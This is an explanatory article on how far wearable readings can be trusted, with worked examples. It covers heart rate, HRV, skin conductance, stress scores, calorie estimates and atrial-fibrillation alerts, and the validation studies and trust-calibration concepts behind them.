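# Over-trust and distrust in wearable readings of heart rate, stress and emotion

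## What a wearable reading is and when trust in it is justified

Wearable devices are small computers, usually watches, wristbands or rings, that hold sensors against the skin and turn the signals into information about the wearer's body. Nearly one in three Americans uses one regularly, according to *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (Lepley, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a review of what smartwatches can and cannot measure. A reading is any number, label, score or other output, such as an alert, that the device shows its wearer. Some readings are accurate and others are weak guesses, but people act on both when they cut a run short, go to bed early, ring a doctor or decide that nothing is wrong.

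Both kinds can appear on a single screen. Garmin's *Widgets*, a page of the company's watch manual, describes a "Health Stats" summary of heart rate, stress and an energy score named Body Battery, and calls all three "measurements". Suppose the screen shows a heart rate of 72 and a stress level of 64. The 72 is a count of beats per minute, which anyone can check with two fingers on the neck and a clock. The wearer has no similar way to check the 64, which is a position on a scale from 0 to 100. Garmin's *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level* defines 51 to 75 as medium stress. The watch calculates the score from small variations in the time between heartbeats while the wearer is inactive, and training, sleep and nutrition also affect it.

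A watch's summary screen doesn't tell the wearer that the evidence for its heart rate reading is much stronger than the evidence for its stress score. At rest, the heart rate is typically off by about two beats a minute. But in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues found that Garmin's stress score was almost unrelated to how stressed 730 students said they felt.

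### Light, heartbeats and sweat

Wrist wearables measure heart rate with light, using a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). A small lamp shines into the skin, and a detector beside it records how much light comes back. Each heartbeat pushes a little more blood into the vessels under the sensor, and the extra blood absorbs more light, so the returning signal dips. The watch counts these dips to measure the pulse. Watches mostly use green light for this and add red and infrared light to estimate blood oxygen.

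The same trace yields heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between successive heartbeats. In an example from *Validity of Heart Rate Variability Measured with Apple Watch Series 6*, one gap between beats lasts 926 milliseconds and the next lasts 954, a difference of 28 milliseconds. Both gaps correspond to a heart rate between 62 and 65 beats per minute, so the heart-rate display would hardly change. According to *Heart rate variability over the decades*, a scoping review, the gaps can vary by 10 to 30% while the rate per minute stays the same.

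Device makers condense many such gaps into one figure in different ways. Apple reports the standard deviation of the gaps. Fitbit and Oura square the differences between neighbouring gaps, average the squares and take the square root. An HRV of 40 from Apple is therefore not equivalent to 40 from Fitbit or Oura.

HRV matters for stress because two branches of the nervous system act on the heart's natural pacemaker. One prepares the body for effort or danger and the other for rest, and the balance between them affects the spacing of the beats. However, optical devices time pulses arriving at the wrist, which trail the heart's electrical beats by a variable delay. Lepley and colleagues accept these readings for following one person's trend during rest or sleep, but warn against treating them as a clinical substitute for HRV from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical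 activity.

To measure electrodermal activity (EDA), electrodes track the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become active. The signal combines a slowly changing level with quick rises that follow a surprise or a sudden demand. Sweat glands respond to emotional stress, but also to exertion, movement and a warm room, as *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* points out.

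Even the raw signal depends on the device. In *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement*, Peeters, Dirks and colleagues (2026) put two EDA sensors about a centimetre apart on the same wrist. Volunteers wore them during breathing exercises, a timed colour-naming task and a virtual walk on a plank 80 storeys up. Across 41 usable pairs of recordings, the average correlation between the two signals was only 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match.

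### Three kinds of reading

Lepley and colleagues distinguish fairly direct measurements from estimates that an algorithm computes from several inputs. For questions of trust, it also helps to separate estimates about the body from estimates about the mind.

A wearable can read pulse almost directly from its light signal. Its software has to find the peaks and discard noisy stretches, but does little other processing. Researchers can also check the reading against an ECG, which is a good reference standard.

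A watch estimates calories with a model because no sensor on the wrist measures energy use. The model typically converts arm movement into a multiple of resting energy use, adjusts the result for heart rate, and adds a resting component calculated from the age, sex, height and weight that the wearer entered. A wearer who enters the wrong weight therefore gets the wrong calorie count even if the sensors work perfectly. Errors often exceed 10 to 20%, according to Lepley and colleagues. Still, energy use has a true value, which a laboratory can measure by having someone live in a sealed chamber.

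Stress and emotion labels are inferences about a state of mind, and better sensors would improve them only to a limited degree. Heart and skin signals mostly reflect arousal (how activated a person is) and are much less informative about valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the state feels). Siepe and colleagues note that excitement, like stress, can raise heart rate and lower HRV, so a wearable may read an enjoyable party as stressful. The usual reference standard is the wearer's own report, which is also imperfect.

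Brands use "stress" for different quantities. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (Jamieson, Chico and colleagues, 2025) lists the inputs to each maker's stress and readiness scores. Withings uses heart rate variability (HRV). Fitbit combines HRV with electrodermal activity (EDA) and sleep, and Garmin combines it with sleep and activity.

Readiness scores, which rate how prepared the wearer is for the day's strain, fit the scheme badly. They combine sleep, HRV, resting heart rate and recent training into one number, using weights the makers don't disclose. Lepley and colleagues find no reference standard for these scores, so it's hard to say what it would mean for a readiness of 81 to be wrong.

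### How a model learns, and where its examples run out

Many modelled and inferred readings come from machine learning, in which a program fits a formula to examples instead of a person writing it by hand. Developers collect stretches of sensor data and give each a label, which is the answer they want from the model, such as "asleep" or "stressed". The model starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers. A training program runs an example through it, compares the output with the label, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the outputs mostly match the labels. The developers then test the model on examples they kept out of training and, if the results are good enough, use it on data without labels.

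Stress readings depend on labels that somebody has to supply. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring*, a systematic review, describes a 2023 study by Chen and Lee. Thirty students solved Sudoku puzzles in a noisy setting, a monitored one and a comforting one, for about 15 minutes each. They rated their stress on a three-point scale after every session, which produced 90 labels in all. The models reached 95 to 99% accuracy, using sensors that included a brain-wave headset. These impressive results come from students doing Sudoku, so they give little idea of how the same models would perform on a nurse halfway through a night shift.

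The reason is that a model picks up whatever went along with the label in its examples. Imagine that every "stressed" example came from someone sitting at a desk. A quick pulse would then be an excellent sign of stress. Put the model on a person climbing stairs and it will probably output "stressed", since it has no examples of stairs and ordinary training gives it no way to output "unfamiliar" instead. (Garmin computes its stress score only while the wearer is inactive, which presumably guards against this particular mistake.)

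Real devices have these problems. Sleep algorithms that depend on movement count a person who lies awake without moving as asleep, so they overstate sleep and miss some of the wakefulness that matters to someone with insomnia. Calorie estimates are markedly worse for people who are overweight or obese, and Lepley and colleagues report recent work on algorithms that take body mass index into account. Part of that error may come from the resting-energy formula rather than from unrepresentative examples. Whatever the cause, an accuracy figure applies to the people and situations tested. A wearer unlike them has less reason to trust the reading, even if the device is working as designed.

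### Trust and reliance

The terms for judging a wearer's trust come from research on industrial machinery and transport. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, start from two kinds of failure, trusting automation too much and trusting it too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

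Lee and See define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which with a wearable means acting on a reading. Trust influences reliance, but so do time pressure, effort, workload and self-confidence. A runner may trust the heart-rate display completely and still ignore it in the last kilometre of a race. Someone who thinks the sleep score is nonsense may still go to bed early when it drops, because an early night has no downside.

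Calibrated trust matches how reliable the reading is in the situation at hand. Over-trust exceeds that reliability. Lee and See call trust that falls short of it "distrust", but in everyday use that word also covers sensible doubt, so "unwarranted distrust" is the safer term. A wearer who disregards a stress score that barely follows felt stress has low but well-calibrated trust, and a maker who persuaded that wearer to believe the score would make their trust less well calibrated.

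Lee and See also distinguish three properties of trust that apply well to a watch. Trust has good resolution when differences in capability produce matching differences in trust. A wearer who trusts everything on the screen at about seven out of ten has poor resolution, and may trust the pulse reading too little and the stress score too much. Trust has functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions instead of the whole machine, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in circumstances, for instance by dropping for the pulse reading during a sprint and recovering afterwards. On this view, "Do you trust your watch?" is a bad question because it doesn't specify which reading or when.

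According to Lee and See, trust in a reading could be justified by the system's performance (what it does and how well it has done it), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). A wearer can establish a track record for pulse readings by checking them for a few minutes, and the process is easy to understand. For Garmin's stress score, Siepe and colleagues could not find enough published detail to reproduce the calculation, and they suspect that the company may have tuned it partly for a pleasant user experience. Wearers are left to compare the score with their own feelings, which they may not treat as decisive if they bought the watch to learn about their stress.

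### Counting both kinds of error

Calibration is harder to measure than to define. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers and found that the most common method compares people's trust in a more reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one. This can show that people tell the two apart, but not whether they trust either too much. Eighteen of the papers instead measured how far people's behaviour departed from the ideal. This comes closer to measuring calibration, though behaviour may have causes other than trust.

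Two rates capture such departures for readings that a person can accept or reject:

over-reliance rate = wrong readings accepted ÷ all wrong readings

under-reliance rate = right readings rejected ÷ all right readings

In an invented example, a device gives 100 readings, 80 right and 20 wrong. The wearer accepts 72 of the right ones and rejects 8, so the under-reliance rate is 8 ÷ 80, or 10%. The wearer accepts 5 of the wrong ones, so the over-reliance rate is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. The table compares this selective wearer with three others who use no judgement. A decision is sound if the wearer accepts a right reading or rejects a wrong one.

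| Wearer | Right readings accepted (of 80) | Wrong readings accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance rate | Over-reliance rate | Sound decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 72 | 5 | 10% | 25% | 87 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| Accepts nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| Accepts three in four at random | 60 | 15 | 25% | 75% | 65 |

A wearer can bring under-reliance to zero by believing every reading, or over-reliance to zero by believing none, so a low value for either rate alone doesn't show that they can tell right readings from wrong ones. The sum of the two rates is more informative, because it comes to about 100% for anyone who cannot tell the difference, however trusting or suspicious they are. The selective wearer's sum is 35%, which requires some ability to tell the difference.

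Accepting every reading still does fairly well in the table, because the device gives 80 right readings for every 20 wrong ones. If users can't tell which readings are wrong, accepting them all is the best policy for this device unless accepting a wrong reading does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A wrong calorie count probably doesn't do that much harm, but a falsely reassuring reading easily could if the wearer has chest pain.

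Now suppose that only 20 of 100 stress labels are right, and that the wearer again has no way to tell which. Ignoring them all gives 80 sound decisions, and if the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad, no other approach would do better. The under-reliance rate is 100%, because the wearer has rejected every right label, but the distrust is still warranted. The rate counts only the right labels the wearer rejected, and whether the wearer was at fault depends on how reliable the labels were and what information the wearer had.

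Both formulas also require someone to sort the readings into right and wrong. Sorting pulse readings takes an ECG and an agreed margin of error, say five beats a minute. Sorting stress readings takes the wearer's own account and a decision about how much disagreement to allow. Nobody can sort readiness scores, so neither rate can be calculated for them.

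## How a watch works out heart rate and rhythm, and where it goes wrong

*Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 earlier reviews covering 17 kinds of measurement. It found better support for heart rate and the detection of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, than for the other 15. But a watch's heart rate error can still grow from two beats a minute at rest to twenty during a run.

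Makers keep their exact algorithms secret, but the general sequence is well known. The watch collects light, filters the signal, removes traces of arm movement, looks for beats, smooths the result and displays it. Each step can introduce a different error.

### From light to a number

Most of the light that returns to the sensor is a steady amount sent back by skin, fat and still blood. The pulse appears as a small ripple on top, which is easier to detect when it is larger relative to the steady part.

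A loose strap shrinks the ripple and lets the sensor shift against the skin. Lertyongphati, Udomkhwamsuk and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of central adiposity on the heart rate and calorie estimation accuracy*, had 40 Thai adults wear four watches at once while they stretched, cycled and ran. Recorded heart rates occasionally dropped to almost zero, which the researchers attributed to loose contact, wrist movement or a poor fit against the skin. A reading that is 20 beats too low is much harder to spot than one near zero, which nobody would believe.

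Tattoos and hair also interfere with the signal, as does melanin, the skin pigment, which absorbs the green light that most watches use. Body fat is associated with thicker skin and fewer small blood vessels near the surface. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) cites computer simulations in which signal quality fell by up to 15% from the lightest to the darkest skin type, and by more than 60% from normal weight to severe obesity. Watches can compensate to some extent. Garmin and Apple devices brighten their light when the signal is weak, according to *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* (Icenhower, Murphy and colleagues, 2025).

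Next, a filter removes anything too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat, such as slow drift and rapid electrical noise. A heart beating 30 to 220 times a minute makes a ripple that repeats between 0.5 and about 3.7 times a second, so the filter keeps roughly that band. It also lets through disturbances that repeat at a plausible heart rate, and walking and running produce many of these.

The watch needs an accelerometer, a sensor that records how the wrist moves, to separate the pulse from movement in its light signal. The software finds rhythms that appear in both the movement signal and the light signal, treats them as arm movement, and subtracts them. Say a runner's heart beats 150 times a minute and their feet hit the ground 170 times a minute. The light signal contains both rhythms, the accelerometer picks up only the 170, and subtraction leaves the 150. But if the runner takes 150 steps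 a minute, the two rhythms coincide and the software may remove the pulse along with the movement.

The subtraction can also be incomplete. The step rhythm may then remain stronger than the pulse, and the watch displays the runner's step rate as a heart rate. Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026), in *Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates*, call this "signal crossover". The error is hard to notice because a runner taking 170 steps a minute could believably have a heart rate of 170. Irregular movement is also difficult to correct for because it has no single rhythm to subtract. One review that Kaplan and colleagues include found that the Fitbit Charge 2 gave consistent readings on a treadmill but not during hand movements such as dusting.

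The software can then measure the pulse either by timing the gaps between peaks or by finding the single rate that best fits several seconds of signal. Timing the peaks gives the individual gaps that heart rate variability and rhythm alerts both need, but a single false peak makes two of those gaps wrong. Finding the best-fitting rate is less affected by noise but gives less detail. With eight seconds of signal, it can only distinguish rates that differ by at least about 7.5 beats a minute (60 ÷ 8), unless the software estimates values in between.

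To measure the gaps between heartbeats precisely, a watch also needs to take frequent light measurements. According to Lepley and colleagues, a sensor sampling 100 to 200 times a second keeps the error in HRV measures below 2%, but at 40 to 50 times a second the error exceeds 20%. Small timing errors largely cancel out in an average heart rate but not in HRV, so the same light signal can produce an accurate heart rate and an inaccurate HRV.

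Atrial fibrillation disrupts both methods. The gaps between beats vary without any pattern, so there may be no dominant rate to find. Some beats also come so soon after the previous one that the heart has barely refilled, and the resulting pulse may be too weak to detect at the wrist. The watch would then count too few beats.

It is unclear by how many beats a minute this throws off current watches. Tudor, Tupu and colleagues (2026) report in *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care* that wrist sensors are off by an average of 2 to 5 beats a minute at rest, and by more during atrial fibrillation. But Kaplan and colleagues found conflicting reviews, with the Apple Watch 4 more accurate in patients with atrial fibrillation than in patients without it, and the Fitbit Blaze reading too low in people with heart conditions.

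Finally, the software smooths the raw estimates, which jump around, by averaging them over time. This average lags behind a changing heart rate. If a heart speeds up steadily from 60 to 130 beats per minute over one minute, and the watch displays the average of the last 20 seconds, the display will be about 10 seconds behind and about 12 beats per minute too low.

Icenhower and colleagues compared a Garmin Forerunner 45 with a chest strap on 29 adults who walked or jogged around a track. Early in the first bout of exercise, the watch read 11 beats a minute too low on average, and it was off by more than 5 beats for 21 of the 29. Once heart rates levelled out, the average difference was 0.2 beats, and the watch was off by more than 5 for only three people. Blood flow at the wrist takes time to respond, which may explain part of the delay.

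Some watches also take readings too rarely to follow a quick change. The Xiaomi watch in the Thai study recorded about one value a minute, so a short sprint could begin and end between two readings. Other devices skip readings when the signal is poor, which keeps unreliable readings from being shown but makes the device look better in accuracy tests.

### How large the errors are

Most of the recent exercise studies use the Polar H10 chest strap as their reference standard. It detects the heart's electrical signal, so skin colour and wrist movement shouldn't affect its readings. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which the strap differed from an ECG by 0.1 to 0.2 beats a minute on average.

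The table gives each watch's mean absolute error, which is the average size of its errors regardless of direction, in beats per minute.

| Watch | Wearers | Rest | Cycling | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch SE | 40 Thai adults (Lertyongphati and colleagues) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Garmin Forerunner | the same 40 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Xiaomi Mi Watch Lite | the same 40 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
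| ThaiSook Watch | the same 40 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 58 Hispanic adults in Miami (Kostrna and colleagues) | – | 2.5 | – |
| Garmin Forerunner 955 | the same 58 | – | 2.9 | – |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch 5 | the same 58 | – | 3.4 | – |
| Fitbit Sense 2 | the same 58 | – | 3.9 | – |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | 25 young adults in Canada (Hung and colleagues) | 2.8 | 6.7 | – |

The Apple and Garmin watches stayed within about three beats per minute on average, while the two cheap watches missed by seven to nine. Three of the four watches in the Thai study did worse at rest than on the bicycle. The rest period lasted only a minute and came straight after stretching, so heart rates were probably still settling. Watches may be more accurate during steady effort with still wrists than during a minute on a chair after moving about.

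Individual readings could be much further off than these averages. For the Garmin in the Thai study, 95% of readings fell between about 11 beats too low and 10 too high. For the ThaiSook, the range was from 35 too low to 24 too high. The figures also make all four watches look more accurate than they would to someone wearing them. Their clocks didn't agree, so Lertyongphati and colleagues shifted each recording by up to five minutes to find the best match with the chest strap. As they acknowledge, this also removed any real delay in the watch, which a runner looking at the screen would still experience.

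How much an error matters depends on what the wearer does with the reading. An American consumer-electronics standard allows errors of up to 5 beats a minute or 10%, and all four watches in Miami met it on average. An error of three beats rarely puts a cyclist in the wrong training zone, but it matters more near a cutoff, such as the 100 beats a minute above which doctors consider a resting heart rate too fast.

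### Skin tone and body fat

Studies disagree about whether watches are less accurate on darker skin. Hung and colleagues cite a systematic review of ten studies, of which four found lower accuracy on darker skin, four found no difference and two had mixed results. Newer research hasn't settled the question.

Their own study found a large difference between skin tones, but only during exercise. The 25 volunteers covered all six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classes skin by how it burns and tans. At rest, the Fitbit was off by 2 to 3 beats per minute in every group. During hard cycling, the average error was 3.5 beats for people with light skin, 14.9 for medium skin and 16.5 for dark skin. The groups were small and differed in other ways too. All eight people with light skin were women, compared with three of the nine with dark skin, so I'd be wary of attributing the whole gap to pigment.

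Icenhower and colleagues found no significant effect of skin tone with their Garmin. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) mostly found none either in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, which measured pigment with an instrument instead of a rating scale. Their 28 volunteers cycled for 40 minutes at four intensities. Darker skin made no difference to the average error of an Apple Watch Series 8 or a Garmin vivosmart 5, and added only about one beat a minute to that of an armband for workplace monitoring.

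But Mulholland and colleagues removed extreme errors before calculating those averages. People with dark skin made up 36% of the sample but produced 56 to 62% of those errors, depending on the device. They also accounted for half of the Apple Watch's missing data and 85% of the armband's, excluding sessions that failed to record. In the Garmin study, the two most extreme outliers also came from the darkest-skinned group.

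This suggests that the results may differ because a weaker ripple usually does little harm but occasionally lets the software lock on to something other than the pulse. A study that drops the wildly wrong readings would then find almost no difference between skin tones, while a study that keeps them could find a large one. Hung and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In hard exercise, the errors for dark skin averaged 16.5 beats, with a standard deviation of 26.5, which points to some huge misses among many smaller ones. Outliers made up only 1 to 3% of Mulholland and colleagues' data, so a dark-skinned wearer of a recent watch can still trust most readings, though a sudden implausible one deserves more suspicion.

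The simulations predict a bigger problem from body fat than measurements have found. Lertyongphati and colleagues divided their volunteers by waist-to-height ratio, a measure of fat around the middle, and found no loss of accuracy in the group with more of it. The Apple Watch was off by 1.4 beats per minute in that group and 1.7 in the leaner one, and the Garmin by 1.6 and 2.8. Their claim that this refutes the concern about fat and optical sensors goes too far, because waist size is a poor guide to the tissue under a watch, and the group's average body mass index (BMI) was 29, far below the severe obesity in the simulations.

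The Miami volunteers are a better test, since 25 of the 58 had a BMI of 30 or more, with an average of 37. Kostrna and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of the average error either. But for heavier people, the watches tended to err more in one direction and their readings agreed less consistently with the reference.

### From heart rate to calories

A wrong heart rate also affects the readings that depend on it. Lertyongphati and colleagues used a published equation that estimates energy use from heart rate, weight and age. For men it is:

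kilojoules per minute = −55.10 + 0.631 × heart rate + 0.199 × weight in kg + 0.202 × age

For a 35-year-old man who weighs 75 kg and cycles for half an hour at 130 beats a minute, the equation gives about 351 kilocalories. If his watch shows 140 instead, the result is 396. An 8% error in heart rate becomes a 13% error in calories because the equation subtracts a large fixed amount, which makes the error larger relative to what remains.

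With a more typical error of three beats, the calorie count would be only 4% out. Errors in opposite directions also cancel over a session, and when Lertyongphati and colleagues put all four watches' heart rates through the equation, even the cheap ones came close to the chest strap. (These were not the calorie figures that the watches themselves display.)

Errors on real watches are far larger than this. In their calorie study, Kostrna and colleagues compared the watches' own estimates with readings from a mask that analyses breath, using what appears to be the same group of 58 people. The average error was 32% for Fitbit, 36% for Apple, 66% for Samsung and 78% for Garmin. Fitbit's figure leaves out seven readings that were more than four and a half times the true value. Some very large errors pull the averages up. FIU News' *The higher your body fat percentage, the less accurate your smartwatch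 is* (2026), an article by the lead author, gives a median error of about 15 to 25%.

Heart-rate errors of two to four beats can't account for calorie errors that large. Most of the calorie error must arise later, when the watch converts pulse, movement and personal details into energy. Consistent with this, the calorie error grew with body fat on all four brands, although the average size of the heart-rate error didn't. Kostrna and colleagues suggest that makers tuned their models on leaner people, though the study's data can't confirm it. Cycling may also be hard for a watch to measure, since the legs do the work while the wrist stays still. One short session on a recumbent bicycle, with rest before and after, doesn't establish how a watch performs over a whole day.

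Apple, Garmin and Samsung all overestimated calories burned on average, which matters for someone trying to lose weight. A person who burns 100 calories, sees 150 and eats to match the reading has eaten 50 calories too many.

### How irregular-rhythm alerts work

In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting properly. Blood can pool and clot there, which raises the risk of stroke. The condition often comes and goes without symptoms, so a device that people wear all day has more chances to detect it than a short test in a clinic.

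The background alert uses the same light signal as the heart rate reading. While the wearer is still, the watch times the gaps between pulses and checks whether they vary in the disorderly way typical of atrial fibrillation. A few early beats or a twitch of the wrist can also produce an irregular stretch, so one stretch isn't enough to trigger an alert. In the Apple Heart Study, the app notified a wearer only after five out of six checks within 48 hours were irregular. Fitbit's algorithm required about half an hour of continuous irregularity.

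Many watches also have a separate ECG function, which the wearer has to start. The wearer touches the crown or a side button with a finger of the other hand, which completes an electrical circuit across the chest, and the watch records for about 30 seconds. Lepley and colleagues report that under controlled conditions this function commonly detects more than 90 to 95% of atrial fibrillation and correctly identifies a similar share of normal rhythms. Skin pigment and body fat don't interfere with the ECG as they do with the optical sensor, but movement and poor contact still can.

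### Why a good test can give mostly false alerts

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. A wearer who has just received an alert needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are true. This value depends heavily on how common the condition is.

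Suppose 100,000 people wear a device with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%.

| | 0.5% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Wearers with the condition | 500 | 10,000 |
| True alerts (95% of them) | 475 | 9,500 |
| Wearers without the condition | 99,500 | 90,000 |
| False alerts (5% of them) | 4,975 | 4,500 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 9% | 68% |

The device is the same in both columns. In the first, healthy wearers outnumber those with atrial fibrillation by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces more false alerts than true ones. Atrial fibrillation is rare in young adults and common in old age, so the same alert is much more likely to be correct for an 80-year-old than for a student.

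This happens with real products. Jena, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Wearable Technology in Cardiology*, describe a group of phone apps with a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 95.8%, but predictive values of only 19 to 38%. Those values would be expected if between 1 and 2.6% of users had atrial fibrillation. Another app, FibriCheck, reached 100% sensitivity and 98.9% specificity in a validation study. Even with that accuracy, only about 31% of its alerts would be correct if 0.5% of users had the condition.

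### The Apple and Fitbit heart studies

Two large studies tested background alerts on the public. The Apple Heart Study (2019) enrolled over 419,000 Apple Watch owners who had no known atrial fibrillation. Over about four months, 2,161 of them (0.5%) received an alert. The researchers posted these people an ECG patch to wear for up to a week, and 450 sent back usable recordings. The Fitbit Heart Study (2022) did much the same with about 456,000 people. Around 1% received an alert, and 1,057 sent back usable recordings.

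The repeated checks keep alert rates low. With a specificity of 95%, the watch would have sent false alerts to about 21,000 people in the Apple study, nearly ten times the number who actually received an alert.

Each study produced two results that press accounts often confuse:

| | Apple | Fitbit |
|---|---|---|
| People with atrial fibrillation on a patch worn after the first alert | 34% | 32% |
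| People with a new alert while wearing the patch whose ECG showed atrial fibrillation at that time | 84% | 98% |

People in the Apple study put on the patch an average of about 13 days after the alert. Because atrial fibrillation comes and goes, a normal week on the patch doesn't rule out an episode at the time of the alert, so the first row doesn't prove that two-thirds of alerts were false.

The second row is a fairer test of the algorithm, because the ECG and the watch recorded the same moments. But an ordinary wearer can't use it to judge a first alert. Everyone in that row had already had one alert, and about a third of the people who returned patches turned out to have atrial fibrillation. In a group like that, alerts from even the 95% device in the example above would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 9% in the general population. Jena and colleagues quote the 84% as the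 Apple Watch's predictive value for atrial fibrillation, without mentioning that it comes from people the watch had already flagged. Neither study recorded an ECG during first alerts, so the share of first alerts that were correct is unknown.

The studies are also weak evidence about missed cases, because only people who got an alert were given a patch. Among the Fitbit users who wore one, roughly a third of those with atrial fibrillation had no matching alert. This isn't surprising, because the algorithm needs half an hour of irregular pulse from someone keeping still.

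Sensitivity is just as uncertain in later reviews. Kaplan and colleagues found figures for the Apple Watch ranging from 41% in one review to 98% in another. They searched for reviews in February 2023, so these figures come from older watches, and they cover several models. Because the figures vary so widely, the absence of an alert shouldn't reassure a wearer who has palpitations.

A normal test after an alert doesn't rule out a rhythm problem, because a short recording can miss one that comes and goes. The watch's own ECG covers only 30 seconds. Even the portable recorders that clinics lend out for 24 to 48 hours find intermittent rhythm problems in only 15 to 39% of cases, according to Tudor and colleagues. To check an alert, a doctor may therefore need to record the wearer's heart rhythm for a week or more.

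## How heartbeat and skin signals become stress and emotion labels

Software that converts pulse and sweat readings into a label such as "stressed" either is trained on examples that people have labelled or uses a formula that its designers chose.

### From signals to features

The software first cuts the signals into short windows, commonly 30 or 60 seconds long, and summarises each window in a set of numbers called features. One common feature of the heartbeat is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences, which is the HRV figure that Fitbit and Oura report:

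RMSSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ÷ n]

Each d is the difference in milliseconds between one gap and the next, and n is the number of differences. For gaps of 926, 954, 930, 962 and 940 milliseconds, the differences are 28, −24, 32 and −22. Their squares add up to 2,868. Dividing by n, which is 4, gives 717, and the square root of that is the RMSSD, about 27 milliseconds. Gaps of 940, 946, 941, 945 and 940 milliseconds have the same average, and so the same heart rate of about 64 beats a minute, but their RMSSD is only about 5 milliseconds.

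According to the systematic review *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults*, RMSSD rises and falls with activity in the parasympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for rest. Stress software therefore treats a low value as a sign of strain. Small timing errors can hide that sign by raising the value. If the watch detects the pulse between the third and fourth of those steadier gaps 50 milliseconds late, the RMSSD jumps from 5 to 58. Real calculations use many more beats, so a single mistake has less effect, but a fidgeting wearer causes many mistakes and may appear deeply relaxed.

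Skin conductance usually lies between 2 and 20 microsiemens, according to *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (Liu and Ning, 2026). Short bursts appear on top of this slowly changing level. Each takes one to three seconds to rise and another two to ten to fall halfway back, so bursts in quick succession overlap. The software has to estimate the slow level and the bursts that add up to the recorded curve. It can then count the bursts in each time window and measure their height and speed. Liu and Ning calculate 116 features from this one signal.

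### From features to a score or a word

Research systems usually pass the features to a classifier trained on labelled examples. A random forest, which did best in Liu and Ning's tests, consists of many decision trees. One tree might check whether a window contains more than four bursts, then whether the slow level is rising, and end at "stressed" or "not stressed". The forest's output is roughly the share of trees that end at "stressed". If 64% do, an app can display "64", or "stressed" if its cutoff is 50.

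A model can score stress reasonably well and still label it wrongly if the cutoff between "stressed" and "unstressed" is badly placed. Liu and Ning trained one model on people doing a memory task and tested it on people in a public-speaking experiment. Given one stressed and one unstressed window from the same person, the model scored the stressed one higher about 83% of the time. But it labelled 95% of the stressed windows and 97% of the unstressed ones as stress.

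Garmin's stress score comes from a proprietary algorithm by Firstbeat, a Finnish company. The algorithm uses HRV to estimate the balance between the two branches of the nervous system every three minutes, according to *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*. Garmin counts scores up to 25 as rest, 26 to 50 as low stress and 76 or more as high stress. When Siepe and colleagues plotted a million of these scores, they found a spike at exactly 25, the upper limit for rest. About 57% of the scores fell between 0 and 25. The researchers can only speculate why, but they suggest that Garmin may want to avoid calling people stressed too often.

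A score of 64 can therefore mean quite different things. A classifier's score expresses how strongly the evidence points to stress, so a mild but unmistakable case could score 95. Garmin, however, presents its 64 as an amount of stress. A wearer cannot tell from the number alone which meaning applies.

### Where the labels come from

*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 public datasets of pulse and sweat recordings. In eight of them, the label comes from the task, so everyone who gives a speech, for example, counts as stressed. Ten use the participants' own reports, and one uses trained observers. Eleven datasets come entirely from laboratories and only four entirely from daily life.

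In WESAD, the best-known laboratory dataset, fifteen people wore a research wristband while they read, watched funny clips, meditated and went through the Trier Social Stress Test, which combines a speech with mental arithmetic in front of an audience. This procedure reliably stresses most people, but someone who enjoys an audience still gets the label "stressed". Speaking also changes a person's breathing, which affects HRV, so a model may partly learn to detect talking.

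Using self-reports as labels avoids the assumption that everyone reacts alike, but people give them infrequently. Singh and colleagues cut the daily-life recordings into hourly stretches to match the reports, so a single report labels a whole hour in which the person may have been calm, startled and bored. Where a dataset had no ratings of arousal and valence, they inferred the ratings from the task or from other reports.

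### Why accuracy drops on new people and in daily life

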